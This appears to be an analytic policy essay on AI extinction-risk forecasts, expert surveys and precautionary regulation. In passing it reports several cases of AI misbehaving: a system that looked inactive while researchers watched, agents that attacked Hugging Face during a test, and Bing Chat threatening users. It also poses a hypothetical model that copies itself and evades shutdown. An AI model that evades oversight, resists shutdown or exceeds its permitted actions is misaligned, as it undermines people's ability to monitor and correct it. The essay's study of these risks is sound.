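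That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy at 99 percent and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Officials may not know how to interpret such figures. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

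### Why a track record does not help

People trust a good election forecaster without asking how she does it, because they can check her past predictions. To show why checking a track record fails for rare events, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who always know the true probability of the events they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true figure, and G does too unless it is below 1 percent, in which case G reports 1 percent. F is clearly better, and G overestimates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000.

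Suppose a judge compares them with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95 percent chance of seeing F come out ahead. The reasoning goes like this:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up a hundredth of the total.
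2. Even on those events, F's average advantage is only about a hundredth of a point. Spread over all events, it is roughly one part in 10,000.
3. After N forecasts, luck still moves an average score by something like 1/√N. For luck to be smaller than F's advantage, √N must be about 10,000, so N must be about 100 million.

With the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the number rises to about a trillion.

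The figure of a hundred million forecasts assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the effect of luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. About 1,000 of those events would have a true probability below 1 percent, and about five of these would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. No forecaster of AI risk has a record nearly that long, so the conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin.

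The thought experiment shows only that inflated estimates could go unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor give separate reasons to think the actual estimates are inflated. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, giving a high estimate has become a way to signal commitment. Logarithmic scoring also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does well to aim high.

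They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they hold that whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That is a fair way to decide who must justify a law, but a poor way to estimate the risk. A forecaster who rated every 1 percent risk at 0.1 percent would also seem accurate for a long time, because such events rarely happen.

### The tournament of 2022

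The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The organisers classed 32 of the experts as AI specialists.

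Participants recorded their own forecasts, then revised them over several stages of team discussion. The organisers could not yet check forecasts for 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting each other's long-range forecasts, a method known as reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not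 extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

Neither group was a random sample. The organisers found that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Wording also affected the answers in a separate survey of the public, where the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 percent to about one in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. People used to working with probabilities would probably be less affected by the wording, but even a small part of that effect would matter.

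Some of the shorter-range questions now have answers. By July 2025 AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, but it does not make the higher ones right. Over all 38 resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of long-term risk.

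Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, acknowledges in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He also describes a follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1 percent, and the concerned group put it at 25 percent. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, the groups understood each other's views well but had hardly changed their estimates. Karger's team looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030, but the best of them could be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

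The two groups disagreed less about AI itself than these figures suggest. Both gave around a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Much of their dispute was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the human population.

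Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a compatible result in *Why They Disagree*, which used language models to analyze arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and seldom over current facts. More facts about today's models are therefore unlikely to resolve much of the disagreement unless they bear on how a catastrophe would come about.

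### Surveys since the tournament

Tokson's claim that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10 percent or more looks too strong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which itself argues for halting the race to build such systems, cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Respondents were asked to assume that someone would build AI able to outperform humans at every task. A differently worded question may explain the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer such surveys, and that averaging many people's guesses does not remove a bias they share.

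*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found, however, that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Reading the research may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read it. The current version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. That is close to the estimate from the tournament's AI experts.

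The largest recent exercise covers a much shorter period and much smaller harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed the three rounds held between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

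Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. They rated AI with dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent. With pragmatic measures, they put the top two risks at about 12 percent each and no risk below 5 percent.

These figures sound far worse than the tournament's, mostly because the threshold for "catastrophic" is lower. Here it means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the harms already cost more than that each year. In the forecasting tournaments they use for comparison, a catastrophe meant around 800 million deaths, and the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

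Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to treat the 18 risks as separate chances of disaster. They expect catastrophes to be correlated, and they did not ask how likely it was that at least one would happen, so any combined total an advocate quotes is not their estimate. The categories also overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest estimate for any single risk.

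Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may be inflated because the experts were specialists in AI risk, many had volunteered, and they judged only their own areas. They also kept the description of pragmatic measures deliberately brief, so experts may have had different policies in mind. Their results are more useful for ranking concerns than for estimating probabilities.

### One restriction, several answers

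In the worked example, the restriction broke even if it cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The table uses the tournament's estimates and assumes that the restriction costs $1 trillion and removes a quarter of the risk, whatever the risk is. The percentiles show the spread within each group.

| Estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | Probability | Cut in percentage points | Average saving | Worth $1 trillion? |
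|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | 3 | $30 trillion | Yes |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 0.75 | $7.5 trillion | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | 0.25 | $2.5 trillion | Yes |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 0.095 | $0.95 trillion | No |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | 0.0625 | $0.625 trillion | No |

The two medians fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so a government that relied on the experts would restrict AI and one that relied on the superforecasters would not. But the superforecasters' median falls short by only 5 percent, and a planner willing to accept a little extra loss as insurance, as Sunstein allows, would choose to restrict AI. Each group is also divided. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the choice depends on a number that nobody can justify to someone who prefers a different one.

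The Delphi figures cannot show whether the restriction is worth its cost. A ten-point cut in the probability of a $100 billion loss saves $10 billion on average, a hundredth of what the restriction costs. Counting deaths would add a great deal to the savings, and $100 billion is only the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe. Still, as with the $1 billion harms in SB 53, the case for an expensive restriction has to rest mainly on larger harms.

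### Breaking the estimate into parts

Tokson thinks the forecasters have more evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. He argues that although extinction by AI has no precedent, the steps leading to it do. Someone has to build an AI more capable than people, that AI has to be misaligned, and it has to wipe people out. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step and multiply them. Machines already beat humans at some games and tests. There are also examples of misalignment, including a system that learned to look inactive while researchers were watching it. For the third step, the precedent is humans, who have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

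The multiplication works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's blog, then called AI Snake Oil, tried it with five steps. He gave 95 percent to very capable AI arriving this century, 65 percent to that AI taking the form of powerful agents before safety becomes easy, 20 percent to some of those agents being misaligned, 50 percent to their being able to take over, and 15 percent to no well-behaved AI stopping them. The product is about 0.9 percent. Changing the last three figures to 40, 75 and 40 percent, which are no easier to refute, raises it to 7.4 percent.

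So the method doesn't produce a reliable number, and the precedents help less than Tokson suggests. The extinction of other species shows that a more capable species can destroy a weaker one, but not how often misaligned software would do the same. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. The method does give people a list of claims they can argue about one at a time, which partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a public explanation. A government could say which step it wants to block and why it believes the step is possible.

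### In defence of forecasting

People who work in forecasting also reply that officials cannot avoid making forecasts. Karger points out to Rodriguez and Harris that participants in a hearing on AI risk already assume the risk is large enough to discuss, though they seldom say how large. Giving a number makes this assumption explicit. A number is also clearer than a word like "negligible", which means different things to different people, and it can be updated as evidence arrives. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion began, while some commentators were still ruling one out in print.

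That is a good argument for forecasting wars, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute. There have been many invasions, and the answer was known within weeks. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, provided the milestones matter outside of tests. The reply is more convincing about disagreement. If one official puts the risk at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, each can ask what would change the other's mind, which is harder when both say that the risk is "real". But this makes forecasts an aid to argument, and an official who uses one that way still has to justify the restriction by other means.

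### Uncertainty does not favour inaction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want a policymaking process that responds faster to new evidence. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, a position they promise to defend in a later essay.

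Several readers of AI Snake Oil pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. One added that a policy should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. This would make Narayanan and Kapoor's own test symmetrical, and some measures that pass their version would be too weak to pass this one.

Their principle about state power has a similar problem. Tokson objects that it would rule out a great many existing laws, since reasonable people disagree about most of them. It also covers only the freedom of people whom a restriction would bind. People whom a dangerous AI might kill have not consented to that risk either, and a government that leaves developers alone has made a decision for them. A better reading of the principle is that governments owe public reasons for whatever they do, and more of them when a policy burdens people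 more. That duty is still demanding, but it also applies when a government chooses not to act.

The published forecasts do not show how far a restriction would lower the risk, which is a problem for both sides. A forecast of extinction by 2100 already accounts for what the forecaster expects governments and companies to do to prevent it. A forecaster who gives a figure of 0.38 percent may believe that the technology is harmless, or that it is dangerous but governments will control it in time. In the second case, it would be a mistake to cite the low figure as a reason not to control it. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its users want is both a way to reduce the risk and part of making a product that sells.

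### When asking for evidence causes delay

In a more political version of the objection, critics want governments to wait for evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for policy based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood how much risk AI adds over existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani took the milder position that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting any "highly committal" policy.

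Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence depends on who gathers it and on what is easy to study. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a full account. Developers fund much of the research on AI, and lawyers advise companies not to put known dangers in writing. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies once called for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues hear the same phrases in the debate on AI. They add that Bommasani's article did not disclose five co-authors' ties to AI companies.

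The comparison with tobacco shows that a demand for evidence can be insincere, but not that this one is, and Bommasani's group may be right whoever pays some of its members. The stronger part of the reply distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for example by making them register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which, like California's disclosure law, produces some of the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules, including outside assessments, whistleblower protections and records of how developers would shut a system down.

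Bommasani's group could accept most of this, since its high standard applies only to highly committal policies. Narayanan and Kapoor could too, because they want measures that make sense across a range of risk estimates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report cited in SB 53, counts predictions and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harms.

One weakness of process rules is that the regulated companies write most of the reports. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to American regulators, describes the danger of information capture, in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. This danger is a reason to prefer outside assessments to a developer's own. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registration practically negligible, which may be true for the large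 developers they have in mind but may be less true for a small firm that crosses a threshold.

### Cheap rules and expensive ones

How much the objection matters depends on the cost of the rule. A reporting and audit law that costs $1 billion in total, a thousandth as much as the restriction in the worked example, breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.0001 percentage points. If it removed a hundredth of the risk, the superforecasters' median estimate would imply a cut of 0.0038 points, 38 times the break-even amount. Even the 0.1 percent estimate from Karger's sceptics would imply a cut ten times the break-even amount. Only someone close to LeCun's position, or someone who thought the law would achieve nothing, would have to reject it. An advocate of such a law can leave the probability open and focus on showing that audits work.

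Narayanan and Kapoor's objection remains serious for licensing, a long pause or a ban. Informed people's estimates differ enough to change whether these measures are justified, and no track record can show which estimate to believe. Advocates of these measures should stop quoting median estimates and explain how the catastrophe would happen, what evidence supports each step and which step the restriction would prevent.

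Evidence of that sort can persuade people who distrust the numbers. Karger's team asked the sceptics what they would think if an independent testing body concluded that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off without human help. They gave this about a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happened, they said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. At 0.1 percent, a restriction that removes a quarter of the risk saves $0.25 trillion on average, far less than it costs. At 1 percent it saves $2.5 trillion, and the sceptics would have reason to support it.

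## The objection that precaution is applied selectively

Certain test results would make Karger's sceptics more worried about AI, but they would not satisfy critics who think precaution is applied inconsistently. These critics accuse advocates of precaution of ignoring the dangers of restriction, singling out AI among many speculative dangers, neglecting the harm AI already does, or profiting from the alarm. An advocate may be guilty of only one of these faults.

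### Restriction has dangers of its own

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because action and inaction both create risks. Hawaii's bill, for example, would have made a developer prove that a medical program was safe before anyone could use it, but keeping a good program off the market can also cause deaths. An official who applied the principle consistently would therefore also have to ask the state to prove that its ban was safe. If neither side could prove its case, she could neither permit the program nor forbid it.

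Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, they trust nature too much, and they judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, which is why the public worries more about air travel than about heat waves. People also dwell on how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is, and they forget that regulation has side effects. These habits could easily inflate fears of AI, which is new and which films have made easy to picture. They could also make people complacent, since nobody can remember an AI catastrophe. The habits are a reason to check the evidence, but they do not show whether people fear AI too much or too little.

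The philosopher Max More proposed an opposite rule, the proactionary principle. He belongs to the transhumanist movement, which advocates using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. His principle places a high value on the freedom to innovate. Under it, governments should count the opportunities that a restriction would forgo, and whoever proposes the restriction bears the burden of proof. Counting lost opportunities is sensible, but the burden of proof has the same fault as Wingspread's. If nobody can show whether a frontier model is dangerous, Wingspread's rule forbids it and More's permits it, regardless of the model's characteristics.

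Bronwyn Howell, of the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), would rather wait for more information. In Pethokoukis and Howell's interview *Regulating AI* (2024), she recalls an early rule that required a man with a flag to walk in front of every car. Lawmakers had runaway horses in mind, but a car was easier to control than a horse, and pedestrians learned to watch for the man instead of the car. She expects AI rules to address the problems of older technology, create a false sense of safety and cost so much that only the largest companies can comply. She would keep legal tools ready for a disaster, similar to the standby power the student demanded in the op-ed.

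Howell notes that researchers at Stanford counted only 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, a minute share of its uses, and that companies have no interest in releasing harmful products. But a low rate of small harms is weak evidence about rare and very large ones, and the companies' interest in safety did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face two years after the interview. Her AEI report, *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), recommends rules for specific applications over general rules for AI. That would work for medical or hiring software, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, when there was no application to regulate.

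An essay in New Humanist also warns that frightened democracies sometimes adopt emergency powers and keep them after the fear has faded. It praises much of the EU's AI Act but notes that the Act has only periodic reviews and no expiry date to force legislators to reconsider it. An expiry date is easy to add, so this is mainly an argument about how to write a restriction.

Sunstein's objection is much weaker against the Rio version, which allows only cost-effective measures. Someone who follows Rio can count the dangers of a restriction among its costs, and this can change whether the restriction is justified. On the AI experts' median estimate, the $1 trillion restriction in the worked example cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points and saved $7.5 trillion on average. If the restriction also raised the probability of other, equally costly catastrophes by 0.70 points, the net cut would be 0.05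 points. That would save $0.5 trillion on average, which is less than the restriction costs. The restriction would break even if the other risks rose by 0.65 points.

Delaying AI might increase other risks, because a well-behaved superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could protect humanity from them. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay gives researchers more time to make such a system safe but leaves people exposed for longer to threats from synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is large relative to the other risks combined, and to increase it otherwise.

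*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) claims that superintelligence adds little risk when biotechnology could destroy civilisation anyway. This is true only if the other dangers are enormous. If they have a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation, an independent 3 percent risk from AI still adds 2.7 percentage points to the total. The other dangers would need a 50 percent chance of destroying civilisation to halve the risk that AI adds.

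A pause of a year or two could also hardly raise the risk from other causes by 0.70 percentage points. The Metaculus forecasts put the risk of near-extinction by 2100 from everything except AI at about 2%, so the pause would have to increase that risk by about a third. A permanent ban might do so if AI would otherwise have removed most of those dangers.

### What a delay would cost

The worked example simply assumes that the benefits people forgo are part of the $1 trillion. Economists have tried to work out how much risk those benefits could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a fixed yearly chance of ending humanity. Society has to decide how many years to run it. It should run the AI for another year as long as

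δ × v < g.

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a person's yearly consumption. In the United States, a year of life is typically valued at about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so v is about 6. With 10 percent growth, society should run the AI if δ is 1 percent, because δv is then 6 percent, but should never start if δ is 2 percent, because δv is then 12 percent.

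Even with the lower risk it should stop eventually, because v rises as people get richer. They have more to lose by dying, and an extra dollar matters less to them. When v reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, but if γ is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a ceiling, however much people consume.

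| γ | Best length of use at 1% yearly risk | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Best length of use at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | None |

The one-in-three gamble in the first row helps critics of precaution, but it disappears if either the risk or γ doubles. Jones describes his two values for the risk, which differ by only one percentage point, as "completely made up", so his model still has the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raised. It still shows that faster growth alone is a poor reason to accept a large risk of extinction, unless people continue to value extra wealth highly as they get richer.

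Jones makes an exception for medicine. If AI also lowers ordinary death rates, people gain years of life, which they tire of less quickly than consumption. Large existential risks can then be worth taking. Bostrom (2026) bases his whole case on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The philosopher, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, now compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

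His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

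At a risk just under 97 percent, everybody dies in almost every possible future, and very long lives in the few others make up for this in the average. Most patients would refuse an operation with those odds. Bostrom then considers models that discount the future, give each additional year of life less value, and let safety research reduce the risk while people wait. In these models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and pointless if progress is negligible. For many model settings, he recommends moving quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

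In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best if future generations also count and the delay lowers existential risk. In the preface to the forum version of the paper, he acknowledges that important factors are missing and that an analysis from this wider point of view might never appear. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. That seems too harsh for a paper that recommends a pause, though anyone who quotes the 97 percent figure without its assumptions deserves the criticism.

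Bostrom's count of daily deaths can also be used to compare the deaths a delay would prevent with those it would cause. Suppose a one-year delay reduced extinction risk by 0.75 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 60 million lives on average. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI would end all death on the day it arrived, the delay would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented. If AI would prevent only one death in a hundred during that year, the delay would cause about 620,000 deaths, roughly a hundredth of the number it prevented. Critics who stress the harm of delay therefore rely on a forecast of medical progress that is at least as speculative as the forecast of catastrophe.

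The models are also sensitive to small choices. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) allows for safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had hidden cases in which pausing was the best option.

### One danger among many

Price quotes critics in the Washington Post who say that people worried about AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". This is unfair to the 2023 declaration, which put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The objection applies better to Hawaii's drafters, who accepted speculative evidence. If speculation is enough, a government must also act on the chance that radio signals will attract a hostile civilisation, and even on the chance that halting AI will leave humanity defenceless against a disease that only AI could cure. Guarding against that disease would require the opposite of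 the original restriction. Sunstein (2005) argues more generally, in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, that the principle does not help anyone make hard choices "in a non-arbitrary way".

Most versions of the principle try to avoid this by requiring a minimum of scientific knowledge as well as a threat of serious damage. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, doubts that AI meets the requirement, because experts disagree so strongly about its dangers and benefits. But experts can disagree about the probability of a catastrophe while agreeing that some of the steps towards it are possible. A principled filter could therefore look at the steps. It might let a danger through only if:

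- someone can describe how the harm would come about, and people have already observed some of the steps;
- the evidence for the danger is stronger than the evidence that restriction would cause an equal one;
- the harm would be very large and hard to reverse;
- an available measure would reduce the risk by enough to cover its cost;
- the people who want the measure can name findings that would make them drop it.

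The hostile civilisation scenario does not meet the standard of evidence, because nobody has observed any of its steps. An asteroid impact easily meets it, given what astronomers already know. The disease that only AI could cure is harder to judge, because epidemics are real but little evidence suggests that a short delay in AI would change the outcome.

The filter has to be applied to each AI scenario separately. Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could build a lasting network of hijacked computers has a precedent in a recent, much smaller attack. A scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone involves more steps that nobody has seen. A scenario can also justify an audit without justifying a ban.

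The filter has consequences that some advocates may not like. Someone who wants outside audits of frontier models because the models might help a terrorist make a virus should also want checks on companies that make DNA to order. Opposing those checks would be inconsistent, but the inconsistency is not an argument against the audits, and the advocate could resolve it by supporting both.

### Present harms

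Governments have limited time and money, so a measure that passes the filter may still displace something more useful. Three days after the open letter of March 2023, a group of researchers made this complaint in a statement published by DAIR (2023), an AI research institute. The letter had cited their well-known paper on the dangers of language models. They objected that it addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, including the exploitation of workers, the use of other people's data without permission, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. One of the researchers, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

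DAIR's statement is less hostile to precaution than it sounds. The researchers wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and they held the builders responsible for making safe tools. This is close to Wingspread's burden of proof. They disagreed with the letter about which harms should trigger precaution.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, argues that the distraction of extinction warnings has already changed the law. In his account, European officials who discussed AI risks before 2023 meant documented problems such as discrimination. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction, praised voluntary rules in the United States moments later, and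 within months was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but he offers no evidence that the warning caused the retreat, and lobbying over costs could have produced the same result. The finished Act also contains binding duties on systemic risk, which would be unexpected if the warnings were a distraction.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the charge largely unsupported. They note that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing the one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown and that organisations working on it have kept their funding. Uuk has a stake in the question because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published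 the 2023 letter, but the bills Newsom signed are a matter of public record. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was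 of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how significant they would be.

If alarming headlines about extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower. The table shows how the headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for the number of tests. This is the probability of getting a result at least this strong by luck alone, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

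| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
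| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the May result on impact fits the distraction hypothesis, and it did not reappear in June with a larger sample. Participants in every group also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that headlines distract individual readers.

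The experiments provide much less evidence about institutions. A reader can give both kinds of harm a high rating, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on extinction has a month less for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured opinions after a handful of headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

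The wording of the new statutes is a better place to look for displacement. SB 53 focuses on very large harm from a single incident. A biased hiring system that wrongs a million applicants one at a time does not qualify, so California's emergency office would not learn of it from the law's incident reports. A reporting system designed for catastrophes will collect little evidence on other harms, though this does not show that legislators would otherwise have passed a law on hiring. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms, and a legislature could follow that advice at little expense by having the same office collect reports of both.

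Campaigners may have a tactical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that talk of extinction has failed to produce a lasting public movement. If they are right, advocates of restrictions would do better to lead with the harms that DAIR listed, provided the restrictions would reduce those harms.

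### Who gains from the alarm

Kayser-Bril's larger claim is that AI companies spread fear of extinction on purpose. He contrasts them with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention to future dangers so that present ones look small and only the makers of the technology seem able to control it. His best evidence is that Musk and other executives signed the March 2023 call for a pause, but none of them paused. He thinks it more likely that the executives saw that the story worked than that they had a secret plan.

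Casper and colleagues make nearly the opposite accusation, comparing the industry's demands for evidence to the tobacco companies' calls for more research. Both accusations could be true of different companies, or of the same company at different times. But if calls for regulation and calls for delay both count as signs of self-interest, the charge fits either position and doesn't predict which one a company will take. Testing it requires asking what the companies would have done if they only wanted to profit from the alarm.

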